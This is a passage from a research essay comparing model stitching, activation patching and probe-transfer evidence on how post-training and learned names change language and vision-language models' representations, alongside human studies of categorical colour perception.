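The base models moved by 0.18 to 1.40, each by nearly the same amount for every text. After post-training, five of the six moved by 3.67 to 10.93, which was more than the ideal amount. Their movement also differed considerably between texts, so the sentence no longer acted as a simple shift in the criterion. The sixth, OLMo 3, moved by 1.21.

This partly reflects a change of scale, because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. Measured in standard deviations of each model's own judgements, the shift was 0.9 to 3.3 before post-training and 2.0 to 5.3 after it. The shift also depended on wording. In the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence mentioned the share of human texts first. A tester should not assume that an instruction meant to move only the criterion had no other effect.

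### Joining the layers of two checkpoints

Sensitivity shows that the readout may have changed, but not where. Laubrock used three methods to locate the change. The first, model stitching, joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) developed it in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* to test whether one network can use another's representations.

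Most studies put a small trained layer at the join, which may make networks seem more compatible than they are. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitched networks could be accurate even when the joined layers came from very different depths. They suspected that the trained layer was producing new representations that happened to work, rather than matching the ones the upper layers normally receive. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that networks trained to rely on different visual cues can still count as compatible by this test. Laubrock avoided the trained layer by joining two checkpoints of one model. Because both descend from the same weights, the upper layers of one can usually use the states of the other directly.

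The table shows d′ for the textbook summaries in two models, each with 32 layers. Only these two had both a checkpoint available to Laubrock from just after supervised fine-tuning and a clear change to locate.

| | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base layers below, fine-tuned layers above | 0.59 (first 8 from base) | −0.01 (first 16 from base) |
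| Fine-tuned layers below, base layers above | −0.50 (first 8 fine-tuned) | −0.48 (first 6 fine-tuned) |

The score depended on the lower layers, and for the negated statements, the repair depended mainly on layers 9 to 16. If fine-tuning had changed only the last steps before the answer, the score would have depended on the upper layers.

Some of the stitched models scored outside the range of their parents, including one that took only its first layer from the fine-tuned Apertus and scored 0.73, better than either parent. On a control task, judging statements of varied facts, the stitched models stayed close to their parents, so stitching does not badly impair judgement in general. This control is limited, because the models did that task well, while the textbook scores were near chance, where small disturbances can reorder the texts. On the chats, using early layers from the base model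 removed at least part of the effect of fine-tuning, but the first 8 fine-tuned layers were not enough to produce it. The evidence that early layers matter is good for the textbooks but incomplete for the chats.

### Exchanging states at chosen positions

Stitching swaps the states at every position. With activation patching, Laubrock could swap only the states for the text, or only those for the words that follow it.

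At layer 16, the Apertus base model kept its d′ of 0.43 for authorship when it received the fine-tuned model's states for the text, but its d′ fell to −0.42 when it received the fine-tuned model's states for the question and the answer cue. The reverse exchange raised the fine-tuned model's d′ from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2 followed the same pattern.

That result is easy to overinterpret, because by layer 16 the later positions have drawn on the text in all the layers below, and a difference that began in the text may have moved to them. Laubrock therefore repeated the exchange at 12 depths. In OLMo 2, exchanging the text's states never transferred the difference in authorship judgements. In Apertus, it transferred a quarter to a half of the difference in many of the layers up to layer 12, and none from layer 14 onward.

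The negated statements show more clearly that the source of a change can differ between models. OLMo 2 and Apertus both learned to handle "not", apparently by different means, and their answers alone would not have shown the difference. When the statement came before the question, the fine-tuned OLMo 2's states for the statement alone transferred 36 percent of the repair to the base model at layer 10, 75 percent at layer 12 and 61 percent at layer 14. The base model's upper layers could use these states without further training. Under the rule from the first section, which counts states at the input's positions as encoding when the input comes first, most of this repair was a change of representation. In Apertus, the fine-tuned states for the statement transferred none of the repair at any layer, while the states after it transferred all of it from layer 12 onward.

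The result also depends on the direction of the exchange. In Gemma 3 4B, with the question first, putting the post-trained model's states for the statement into the base model transferred at most 19 percent of the repair. But putting the base model's states for the statement into the post-trained model cut its d′ from 3.42 to 0.09 at layer 11. The new representation did little by itself, but the new readout apparently could not work without it. A tester who tried only the first direction would have concluded that the representation hardly mattered, and one who tried only the second would have concluded that it accounted for the whole repair.

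Laubrock's conclusion that post-training mainly changed the readout seems fair for authorship, except in the early layers of Apertus. It fits the negated statements less well. In all four models tested, the states for the statement made some contribution in layers below the middle of the network, and in OLMo 2 they contributed most.

### Moving a probe between checkpoints

The third method, probe transfer, trains a probe on one checkpoint and tests it on the other. If the probe works equally well on both, the same direction separates the classes in both. For authorship, probes on the text positions lost an average of at most 0.15 in d′ at any depth. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, the average loss was 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. So fine-tuning seems to have rearranged the representations at the last position much more than those at the text positions.

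This test has little power when the probe is nearly perfect, because even a worse direction may separate the classes completely. At the text positions, 89 percent of the textbook results were at the ceiling. The chats were more informative, and the largest loss there was 0.16.

Probe transfer would also miss the change that matters most for categorical perception. If training pushed tobs and veks apart at their boundary without rotating the direction between them, the old probe would work as well as before.

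### Teaching a readout on purpose

Differences in the fine-tuning data may explain why post-training hurt one judgement and helped another. Laubrock searched the data for OLMo 2 and a sample of the data for Apertus, and found many requests in both to judge whether statements were true (2,685 for OLMo 2) but none to judge who had written a text. This fits the idea that models learn a good readout only for questions that have good examples in their training data, but the two judgements also differ in other ways.

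Laubrock tested the idea more directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model under five conditions. All five used 20,000 ordinary conversations, and four added nearly 2,000 judgements of German news articles. One of these four had correct authorship labels, another had the label "AI" on the more formal articles, whoever had written them, and a third had random labels. The fourth had an unrelated question about the topic of the same articles. The table gives the average d′ over three runs.

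| Test texts | No added judgements | Correct labels | Formality stereotype | Random labels | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Short chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Correct labels greatly improved scores on news and textbooks but lowered them on chats. Practice at answering questions about texts cannot explain this, since neither random labels nor the unrelated question had a similar effect. The stereotype that AI texts are more formal helped on the textbook summaries, where it was true. On the newspaper segments and chats, where the AI texts were less formal, scores were lower than with random labels, but the difference was not reliable.

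Probes at the last position detected authorship about as well after this training as before it. At the text positions, probes trained on either the base or the fine-tuned model worked almost as well on the other. At the last position, switching models lowered the probes' d′ by 2.09 on the newspaper segments after training on correct labels, but it also lowered d′ by 0.86 after training on random labels, which had taught the model nothing useful. A large change in the representation at the last position is therefore weak evidence that the readout has improved.

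The experiment also offers a better test than a probe's accuracy of whether a model uses what it represents. Laubrock trained a probe on news in the original base model and applied it to the 300 chats, where it tended to give the opposite of the correct label. If the models trained on correct labels had learned to read out what this probe measures, they should have made the same mistakes on the same messages. Their answers did follow the probe's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.68, while the correlations for models given random labels, an unrelated question or no added judgements were between −0.12 and 0.04.

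Any two systems that had learned about news might agree to some extent, so Laubrock compared the answers with the scores of a word-frequency classifier trained on the same articles. The classifier's scores correlated with the answers at 0.32, but at only 0.06 after controlling for the probe's scores. The probe's scores still correlated with the answers at 0.63 after controlling for the classifier's. This is much stronger evidence than a high d′ for the probe alone, but it is still a correlation and does not identify the direction the model uses.

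The experiment also does not explain the fall in authorship judgements after ordinary post-training. The condition with no added judgements did not reproduce that fall, perhaps because it used about 2 percent of the original conversations and a lighter form of fine-tuning.

### Pictures with a frozen encoder

Two studies of vision-language models suggest the same distinction. The frozen-encoder experiment in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, mentioned in the first section, used Qwen3-VL 8B and 4,900 questions about simple diagrams of labelled shapes joined by arrows. Training with the encoder frozen raised accuracy on the direction of an arrow from 53.9 to 70.8 percent (guessing gives 50), and training the encoder as well raised it only to 72.7 percent. The encoder's training mattered more for questions about whether a path ran from one shape to another through a third, where accuracy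 rose from 55.9 to 59.1 percent with the encoder frozen and to 68.0 percent when it was trained too.

Probes inside the language model gave much the same results before and after training, which fits the researchers' view that the signals were already there. They acknowledge that simple probes might have missed a change, and their own data make this a serious possibility. Probes on single patches in the encoder could barely detect the direction of an arrow, yet the language model learned to answer the question from that encoder's unchanged output. The output must have contained the information in a form the probes could not detect, perhaps spread over several patches.

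The probes also erred in the other direction. Some at first reached 100 percent accuracy on the colour of a particular shape by detecting the colour of whatever patch was present, regardless of whether it belonged to that shape. Adding diagrams without that shape removed the shortcut.

The same study tested which information the model was using. The researchers replaced the states at positions where a probe succeeded with an average state, then compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing the same number of random positions. For questions about a shape's outline, accuracy fell by 52.0 points more than in the random control at the language model's input, by 10.4 points more at layer 18, and by no more at layer 35. Probes could still decode the outline from the picture's positions in the late layers, but the answer no longer depended on those states.

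### Vision training and the meaning of words

*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compares seven language models with vision-language models built from them. The tests used only text. For example, a model might read that a scene contained a dog and then have to say whether it contained a mammal. The model with vision training did better in six of the seven pairs.

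Better knowledge of which things are mammals does not explain the advantage of the models with vision training. When Qin and colleagues asked directly whether one thing was a kind of another, the two models in most pairs performed about equally well. The two models in each pair also arranged words similarly in the layer that converts hidden states into output, with a correlation of 0.95 or more. But in the Qwen2.5 pair, the only one they examined more closely, the model with vision training separated questions about a true relation (dog and canine) from questions about a false one (dog and bird) more cleanly in its final hidden state.

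Qin and colleagues conclude that vision training helped models apply knowledge that had hardly changed, though they note that their evidence is not causal. The small change they describe is in the vectors for words on their own. The hidden states for words in context did differ between the two Qwen2.5 models, so the improvement could include a change in how the model represents the scene or the question. For the same reason, comparing the stored vectors for "tob" and "vek" would be a poor substitute for comparing the states that the squiggles produce.

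### From texts to squiggles

Authorship and truth are not perceptual categories. Neither has a physical scale on which a tester could space texts equally, so Laubrock had no matched pairs and could not test for stretching at a category boundary. Laubrock's numbers also may not apply to pictures, because a language model receives text as words but receives a squiggle through an encoder, which training may also change.

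The method carries over more easily. A tester can show both copies of a model two squiggles, ask afterwards whether they are the same, and exchange the states at the squiggles' positions at many layers. If the trained copy's states improve the untrained copy's discrimination at the category boundary, training has changed the representation in a way the old readout can use. If only the states after the squiggles produce the improvement, and this holds from the earliest layers, a change of readout is more likely. Patching in both directions guards against cases like Gemma 3 4B, where the new readout relied on a new representation. The second squiggle's states may already contain a comparison with the first, so the tester should also exchange the first squiggle's states separately.

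## Learning a name compared with learning to see a difference

A model that has learned names for two squiggles can tell them apart by comparing the names, and the names also give it more to say about the squiggles. If the model matches squiggles better and talks about them more confidently after training, the names alone may be the cause.

### Shapes with and without names

Shahgir and colleagues first tested models that had learned no new names. Each question had two pictures. A label marked one shape in the first picture, and the model had to find the same shape among four in the second, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Some questions used ten common shapes, such as stars and circles, and others used squiggles. The model either had to answer at once or could write out its reasoning first.

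A third measure used the model's hidden states instead of its answers. For each patch of the marked shape, the researchers found the most similar patch in each of the four candidates, then chose the candidate with the greatest overall similarity. The paper calls this probing, but it involves no trained classifier. The table gives the percentage correct on each measure, with the hidden-state result taken from the best layer.

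| Model | Common shapes: at once | Common shapes: with reasoning | Common shapes: hidden states | Squiggles: at once | Squiggles: with reasoning | Squiggles: hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | 54.1 | 97.3 | 100 | 29.0 | 27.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Gemma3-4B | 50.6 | 70.5 | 98.9 | 30.5 | 32.3 | 91.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.1 | 90.9 | 89.5 | 32.6 | 31.4 | 90.4 |

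Squiggles look more alike than a star and a circle do, which could explain some of the difference. In Qwen3VL-2B, matching from hidden states was also worse for squiggles. But similarity can't explain the results for InternVL3.5-14B, whose hidden states matched both kinds of shape equally well. After reasoning, it still found the right common shape 90.9 percent of the time and the right squiggle only 31.4 percent, so it had enough information about the squiggles but did not use it.

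Written reasoning helped most models with shapes that have names but made Qwen3VL-8B much worse at squiggles. In one example, Qwen3VL-2B described a "roof-like" structure at the top of a tangled squiggle and used this invented feature to choose its answer.

The pattern was similar in photographs. When Qwen3VL-8B had to match points on objects, its best score was 65.3 percent for parts with common names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and 47.9 percent for places without common names, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. Matching the points from the model's hidden states gave 68.6 and 61.6 percent, a much smaller difference.

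Celebrity faces had an advantage besides their names. Qwen3VL-2B matched celebrities it could name 77.1 percent of the time and computer-generated strangers 41.1 percent of the time, but matching based on its hidden states was also more accurate for the celebrities (97.2 against 70.8 percent). Familiar faces may produce more distinctive representations, or the hidden states may already contain the celebrity's name.

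### Reading words from hidden states

Shahgir and colleagues looked for names inside the models using the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from an intermediate layer into a word as if it had come from the final layer. At a position showing part of a star, the lens produced unrelated words such as "and" for about the first 30 layers of Gemma3-12B. Approximate descriptions such as "pointed" then appeared, followed by "star" at about layer 34 and "five" in the deepest layers. For one squiggle, the lens produced "legs".

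Each shape covers several patches, so it produces a set of words. The researchers measured how much the sets for two shapes, A and B, differ with the Jaccard distance:

D = 1 − (number of words in both sets) / (number of words in either set).

Suppose one squiggle gives "line", "curve" and "legs", and another gives "line" and "curve". They share two of the three words, so the distance is 0.33. If training changes the first set to "line" and "cup" and the second to "line" and "anchor", they share one of three words and the distance is 0.67.

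In both Gemma3-12B and Qwen3VL-8B, common shapes had larger distances than squiggles from layer 4 onward. The later layers are better evidence that names are responsible, because the measure counts any difference between words, even meaningless ones, and the lens is unreliable in early layers, where the model may represent something in a form that the final conversion into words can't decode.

### Teaching names to squiggles

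Shahgir and colleagues then taught Qwen3VL-2B and Gemma3-4B a different name for each squiggle. Unlike the tobs and veks in the first section, these squiggles did not belong to larger categories. The names were ordinary words such as "cup", people's names such as "Mary", or random strings such as "0QK2Z2".

The models trained on one picture at a time, each containing at most two shapes. They learned to name a shape, choose its name from a list, say whether it was a cup, or point out which of two shapes was the arrow. They never practised matching shapes between pictures. The table shows how often they matched the squiggles correctly after training when they had to answer immediately.

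| Names taught | Qwen3VL-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| People's names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary words | 86.0% | 50.5% |

All three kinds of name helped both models, though a different kind worked best in each. In Qwen, the names that improved matching most also produced the largest Jaccard distances. The paper cites this as evidence that Qwen was matching names, but it is a correlation across only three sets of names in one model.

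The clearest evidence is in the trained Qwen model's reasoning. The model had learned to call one squiggle "brick" and described it as "a stack of bricks, which is a rectangular block with a roof". It then found the other "stack of bricks" and answered correctly. Most of this description comes from the meaning of "brick" and does not fit a squiggle. If a tester had asked only how the squiggle looked, they could have mistaken the answer for a report of a new perception.

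The squiggles also became easier to match from the models' hidden states after this training. In Qwen, the improvement appeared in every layer. In Gemma, accuracy fell sharply after layer 4 and recovered at layer 19, as it did for common shapes in the untrained model.

Learning names could have this effect in at least two ways. The states at the picture's positions may contain the learned name, so two pictures of the "cup" squiggle match because the states for both contain "cup". Or the model may encode the shape itself more consistently. The improvement in Qwen's early layers is some evidence for the second explanation, but the logit lens could easily miss a name in those layers.

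Practice with the pictures could also have caused the improvement, regardless of the names they were paired with. The researchers altered the training pictures heavily, and learning to recognise each squiggle despite the changes may have made the models' representations more stable. The random-name control described earlier would show whether practice alone was enough.

### Training on the comparison itself

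In another experiment, Shahgir and colleagues trained the original models directly on matching, with 1,000 pairs of pictures and no names. Each training squiggle was a curve drawn through 30 random anchor points. Both models then matched 98.7 percent of new squiggles with 30 anchor points. On far more tangled squiggles with 100 points, Qwen scored 61.4 percent and Gemma 63.2 percent.

They also tested the models on mazes made of straight lines and right angles, which look nothing like squiggles. Before training, the models scored between 24 and 37 percent. After training, Qwen scored between 82 and 99 percent on the four smaller maze sizes, and Gemma scored at least 97 percent. On the largest mazes, Qwen scored 62.8 percent and Gemma scored 81.1 percent.

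Learned names can't explain the transfer to new shapes, because neither model had learned a name for any maze. The models could still have invented temporary descriptions, such as "the one with a gap at the top". The Jaccard distances are some evidence against this, because in Qwen they were smaller after direct training than after training with ordinary words, even though direct training gave higher accuracy. A full comparison would also require using the mazes to test the models that had learned names, which should do little better on them than before.

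Other results are harder to explain by a skill that doesn't depend on names. Direct training also helped the models match points on photographed objects, but mainly on parts with names. Qwen improved by 15.7 percentage points on named parts and 5.7 on unnamed ones, and Gemma by 9.4 and 2.1. A purely visual skill should have helped about equally with both, so the training may also have made the models better at using names they already knew. With faces, Qwen improved more on strangers than on celebrities, while Gemma did the opposite.

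Direct training also affected what Qwen wrote. Qwen described the differences between pairs of computer-generated scenes, and another model rated the descriptions from 0 to 10. The average rating rose from 4.5 to 5.1 after training on squiggles. The gain is small, but the training involved only comparison and taught Qwen no new words.

Transfer to mazes distinguishes matching by name from matching by shape, but it doesn't show whether the model's representation changed. Gemma's hidden states already matched 91.7 percent of squiggles before training, so the model may only have learned to use them. Measuring the hidden states again after direct training, and exchanging them between the two copies as in the last section, would help show which happened.

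The transfer test is also harder to apply to tobs and veks. Their names follow a rule about bend, so a trained model can name a squiggle it has never seen and could pass the test by comparing names. Two tobs are a better test because they share a name, so the model can only tell them apart by their shapes. But categorical perception predicts the largest gain in telling a tob from a vek, and names also help most with that pair.

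### A new word in an otherwise unchanged model

Shahgir and colleagues could not teach a name without also changing how their models processed pictures. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) used a method that rules out such a change, though only with text. A language model stores an embedding for each word or piece of a word, the vector that enters the first layer when the word appears. The researchers added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT and trained only its embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

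Each new word stood for a style of answer, such as flattery, refusal or a single sentence. The researchers took 700 questions and added to each a request for an answer in that style, using the new word without explaining what it meant. They paired each prompt with three answers in the style. Training then adjusted the word's embedding so that the word made such answers more likely.

When the researchers asked what the new words meant, the model often defined them correctly. For a word that produced wrong answers, its definition described such responses as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The training data had contained examples of these wrong answers but no description of them.

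The hidden states for any text without the new word can't have changed, because they depend only on the text and the model's weights, and both are the same as before. Even in a text that contains the word, only the states from that word onward can differ. The model can therefore report something new while processing all its old inputs exactly as before, so its ability to explain a new word is not evidence that anything else in it has changed.

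A description may also be wrong. Hewitt and colleagues checked each one with what they call plug-in evaluation. They removed the new word from the prompt, put the model's own description in its place, and measured whether the answers still had the style. The score is

(result with the description − usual result) / (result in the training examples − usual result),

so 0 percent means that the description had no effect, and 100 percent means that it worked as well as the training examples. The researchers tested single synonyms and longer descriptions. The starting word in the table is the existing word whose embedding they copied before training began.

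| Style | Starting word | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | 36% | 39% | 24% (voluminous) |
| Short answers | accurate | 105% | 110% | 58% (identical) |
| One sentence | accurate | 98% | 98% | 86% (statement) |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | 103% | 32% | 5% (single) |
| Flattery | single | 103% | 100% | 33% (unparalleled) |
| Refusal | single | 95% | 76% | 44% (nonfunctional) |
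| Wrong answers | single | 103% | 127% | 24% (tiny) |

The average was 92 percent for the new words, 83 percent for the long descriptions and 39 percent for the best synonyms.

Many of the synonyms seem to describe the starting word. For frequent use of "like", the model offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". For short answers, it offered "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Asking for an "accurate" answer scored 27 percent for shortness, so part of a synonym's effect may have nothing to do with the new word's training. Running the same test on the starting words would show how large that part is.

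The long descriptions scored better, but the model had help writing them. It answered 12 questions about each word, and a second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the replies into one instruction. Most of the questions also asked for an answer in the new style, so the replies could display the style as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", where Gemini may have detected how often the word appeared. A high score therefore shows that the replies revealed the style, but not that the model knowingly described it.

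The strangest synonym was "lack", which the model offered for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, a score of about 65 percent by the formula above. The word also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models in ways people would not expect.

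The reply that contained "lack" held a useful clue to how the model would behave, but it also falsely stated that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". A tester who judged the reply by how sensible it sounded would probably have discarded it. Plug-in evaluation avoids that mistake, but it tests only whether a description produces the right behaviour, not whether the model's internal states caused the description.

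These words stand for ways of answering and can be used without seeing anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model would describe pictures. But the method would make a good control for the squiggles. A team could train only the embeddings of "tob" and "vek" in a vision-language model and freeze everything else. If each squiggle came before the question, the model's hidden states for the squiggle would be identical to those in the untrained copy. If this version also answered that tobs and veks "look different", the same answer from a fully trained model would be poor evidence of a changed representation. The control would work only if training the two embeddings were enough for the model to apply the words correctly, which it might not be.

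### Interfering with names in people

Researchers have tried to stop people from using words they already know, because they can't freeze a person's visual system while teaching them a new one. *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007), the experiment on shades of blue mentioned earlier, compared English speakers with Russian speakers. Russian has no single word for blue and requires a choice between "goluboy" (lighter) and "siniy" (darker). People saw three blue squares at once and chose which of the lower two matched the top one. They did this with no other task, while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, or while remembering a pattern of black squares.

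When the shades were similar, Russian speakers answered 124 milliseconds faster if the two lower squares had different Russian names. This advantage was 109 milliseconds when they also had to remember the pattern. When they had to rehearse the number, they were 64 milliseconds slower when the names differed, though this reversal was not statistically significant. English speakers showed no reliable advantage in any condition.

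Winawer and colleagues argued that the names affect the comparison while it is happening. They reasoned that years of speaking Russian had not permanently sharpened vision at this boundary, because a permanent change should persist while speakers rehearse digits for a few seconds. They could not tell whether language changed the activity of visual areas through feedback or only affected a later decision.

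The basic effect may be less reliable than its fame suggests. In *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) repeated the comparison without a second task and found no speed advantage at the boundary between the two blues, although Russian speakers did show one at the boundary between light blue and green. The boundary between the two blues also moved when they showed light or dark shades more often, much as the borders did in the saber game described earlier.

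Martinovic and colleagues also questioned the original colours. Dark shades are harder to tell apart on a light background, so people may have been slower on the dark pairs that shared a name because of the shades rather than the name. This could explain an advantage for colours with different names, but it doesn't easily explain why rehearsing digits removed the advantage, since the colours were the same in every condition. Their retest weakens the earlier result but doesn't disprove it, because it used 15 of the original 20 colours and a rather different group of Russian speakers, many of whom had also spoken Estonian since early childhood.

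*Is color "categorical perception" really perceptual?* (2003) repeated an earlier result in which a verbal task removed the advantage for colours from different categories. But when people did not know in advance whether the next interrupting task would be verbal or visual, the verbal task no longer removed the advantage. People may therefore rely on names partly as a strategy, which they change when the task changes.

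In *Categorical Perception of Color in Tracking Depends on Language*, Sun, Gao and Zhang (2019) had people track coloured objects. Memorising eight digits had no effect on the category advantage, but memorising colour words reduced it. With digits alone, they might have concluded that names played no part. *How language mode affects colour perception* reports a related effect in people who spoke both Lithuanian and Norwegian, whose colour discrimination resembled that of Lithuanian or Norwegian speakers depending on which language the verbal task used. A fixed change in vision cannot explain a difference that varies with the language in use.

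In *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language*, Perry and Lupyan (2013) point out that researchers have no working theory of how verbal interference works. The verbal tasks range from repeating "a, b, c" to answering questions, and the comparison tasks are often easier or harder than the verbal ones. In one line of research on how people understand false beliefs, a verbal task seemed especially disruptive until other researchers matched the verbal and comparison tasks for difficulty and found them equally disruptive.

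Perry and Lupyan also describe a possibility between learning a name and learning to see a difference. Seeing a colour may automatically reactivate its name, and the name may then briefly alter how the colour is perceived. A verbal task would then remove a real but temporary effect on perception. So if a verbal task removes a category effect, the effect probably depends on names at that moment, but it may still be perceptual. If the effect survives, the task may have failed to block the names.

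Forcing a model to answer at once is a weak form of interference. It prevents the model from writing names down, but the logit lens finds names inside the model before it has written anything. A stronger test would let the question's positions attend to the picture only in layers before names appear at the picture's positions. If the advantage at the boundary between tobs and veks remained, names at the picture's positions could not be the cause, though the model might still work out a name at the question's positions.

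### What names do to colours inside a network

*How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, by Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues (2026), compares representations before and after naming, which the experiments with Russian speakers could not do. The network simulates 12 areas of the brain involved in vision, language and movement. It first learned two shades of blue and two of green without words. The researchers then made two copies of the network. They taught the "Russian" copy a separate word for each blue and the "English" copy one word for both. Both copies learned a single word for the two greens.

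Before naming, the distance between the two blues in the network's visual areas was 7.27. It rose to 7.62 in the Russian copy, which learned different names for them, and fell to 7.02 in the English copy, which learned one name for both. The greens moved closer together in both copies, from 7.18 to about 6.75. So naming changed the distances between colours even in the visual areas. The difference between the copies was much larger in the areas that link vision with language, where the two blues were 7.17 apart in the Russian copy and 3.26 in the English one.

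The network's design makes this result likely. Its learning rule strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, and the researchers activated each colour together with its word. When the network is later shown the colour, the word's neurons can become active too and affect the visual areas, much as Perry and Lupyan suggest. Testing the network with its language areas switched off would show whether the visual areas had changed permanently. The experiment used only two shades of each colour, so it had no matched pairs and can't show stretching at a boundary.

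Gokan and Shapiro (2026), in *Alignment and Refinement*, compared 21 existing networks, some trained only on images and others on images and language. They showed each network patches that differed only in hue and measured how similar its responses were at every layer. The networks trained with language had stronger versions of small distinctions already present in the image-only networks, rather than new colour categories. Language also made the categories more consistent across networks and across the layers within each network.

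This comparison is between different networks, so the training images could account for some of the difference, as they could in Akbarinia's study of CLIP. But if the finding is right, the result could depend on where a tester puts the new boundary. A boundary between tobs and veks might produce a large stretch at an amount of bend where the untrained model already separated squiggles slightly, and a small stretch elsewhere. The controls described earlier, with boundaries in different places and the untrained model as a baseline, would show how much of the stretch was there before training.

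## Changed attention: more weight on a feature or a change at the boundary

A tob and a vek may also move apart because of selective attention, if the model has learned to give more weight to every difference in bend. The size of the change within each category shows whether the boundary contributed.

### Eight squiggles and a gain of 1.5

In a hypothetical set of eight squiggles, the bend increases in equal steps, and the category boundary lies between the fourth and the fifth. Before training, each squiggle is 1 unit from its neighbours in the model's hidden states. If training multiplies every difference in bend by 1.5, the distance across the boundary becomes 1.5, but so do the six distances between neighbours within the categories. The ratio of the distance across the boundary to the average distance within the categories is still 1, as it would be for any other multiplier.

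Local stretching raises the ratio. The table compares several possible changes. "Gain" is the average distance within the categories divided by its value before training.

| Change | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 (boundary) | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even gain | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
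| Local stretching | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Attention concentrated near the boundary | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.13 | 1.32 |

An even gain keeps unequal steps in the same ratio. If the boundary step's ratio is 0.8 before the gain, it is still 0.8 afterward, so the tester should look for a change in the ratio, not a value above 1.

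The pairs also have to differ in bend alone. Suppose a tob and a vek differ by 1 unit of bend, while two tobs differ by 0.6 units of bend and 0.8 of length. If the model represents bend and length along separate directions, both pairs are 1 unit apart, because √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. A gain of 1.5 on bend makes the first distance 1.5 and the second √(0.9² + 0.8²), or about 1.20. The ratio of the first distance to the second rises from 1 to about 1.25, although nothing has changed at the boundary.

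In the last row of the table, the hard case, the extra precision near the boundary may last only while the model is preparing to name a squiggle. *Task-dependent recurrent dynamics in visual cortex* (2017) reports a similar effect in brains, where neural responses to colour became more sensitive around the category boundary while the task was to categorise colours. The ratio cannot distinguish a temporary change from a lasting one. The smooth rise towards the boundary doesn't help either, since the theory of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal predicts a similar shape for stretching that comes from learning. The tester has to change the task and see whether the stretching remains.

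### A gain with no boundary effect

Psychologists use the term "acquired distinctiveness" for an even gain in discrimination along the relevant dimension. Goldstone's experiment with squares found both this gain and an extra one at the category boundary, but the extra gain has been harder to find with more complex objects.

Folstein, Palmeri and Gauthier (2014), in *Perceptual advantage for category-relevant perceptual dimensions*, tested 22 students with artificial objects that varied in shape and moved back and forth at different angles. Twelve students learned to sort the objects by angle of motion and ten by shape. Before and after two sessions of this training, all the students judged whether two objects shown one after the other were identical or slightly different.

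Sensitivity rose for the dimension that had mattered in training and did not change reliably for the other. The improvement was about the same whether or not a pair crossed the boundary (p = 0.84). According to Folstein and colleagues, 14 people would have been enough to detect boundary effects as large as those Goldstone found. The study could have missed a much smaller effect.

Other experiments have found boundary effects with faces, and with a single series of shapes changing gradually from one form to another. Learners of that series had no irrelevant variation to ignore, and Folstein and colleagues suggest that such variation may weaken the effect. This suggestion is far from settled, because Livingston and colleagues found an effect only with more complex stimuli, which is almost the opposite. It would be easy to test the suggestion in a model by training one copy on squiggles that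 vary only in bend and another on squiggles that also vary in length and thinness.

### Categories that change with the question

An even gain could still be a temporary effect of the task. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* (2019) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which people sorted artificial stimuli by either shape or motion. Stimuli that differed in the feature people were sorting by produced less similar patterns in visual cortex than stimuli that differed in the other feature.

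*Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required* (Poncet, Batziou and Chakravarthi, 2025) reports such a change with categories that the participants already knew. They saw photographs of birds, other animals and vehicles for 150 milliseconds each. In some blocks they pressed a key to say whether the photograph showed an animal, and in others whether it showed a bird. No photograph appeared twice. The researchers recorded electrical activity from 64 scalp electrodes and analysed data from 17 people.

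When participants were asked about animals, a classifier could barely distinguish the signals for birds from those for other animals. When they were asked about birds, it could distinguish them from about 140 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, even though the participants had learned nothing new about birds in between. The difference between the tasks was reliable from 245 milliseconds.

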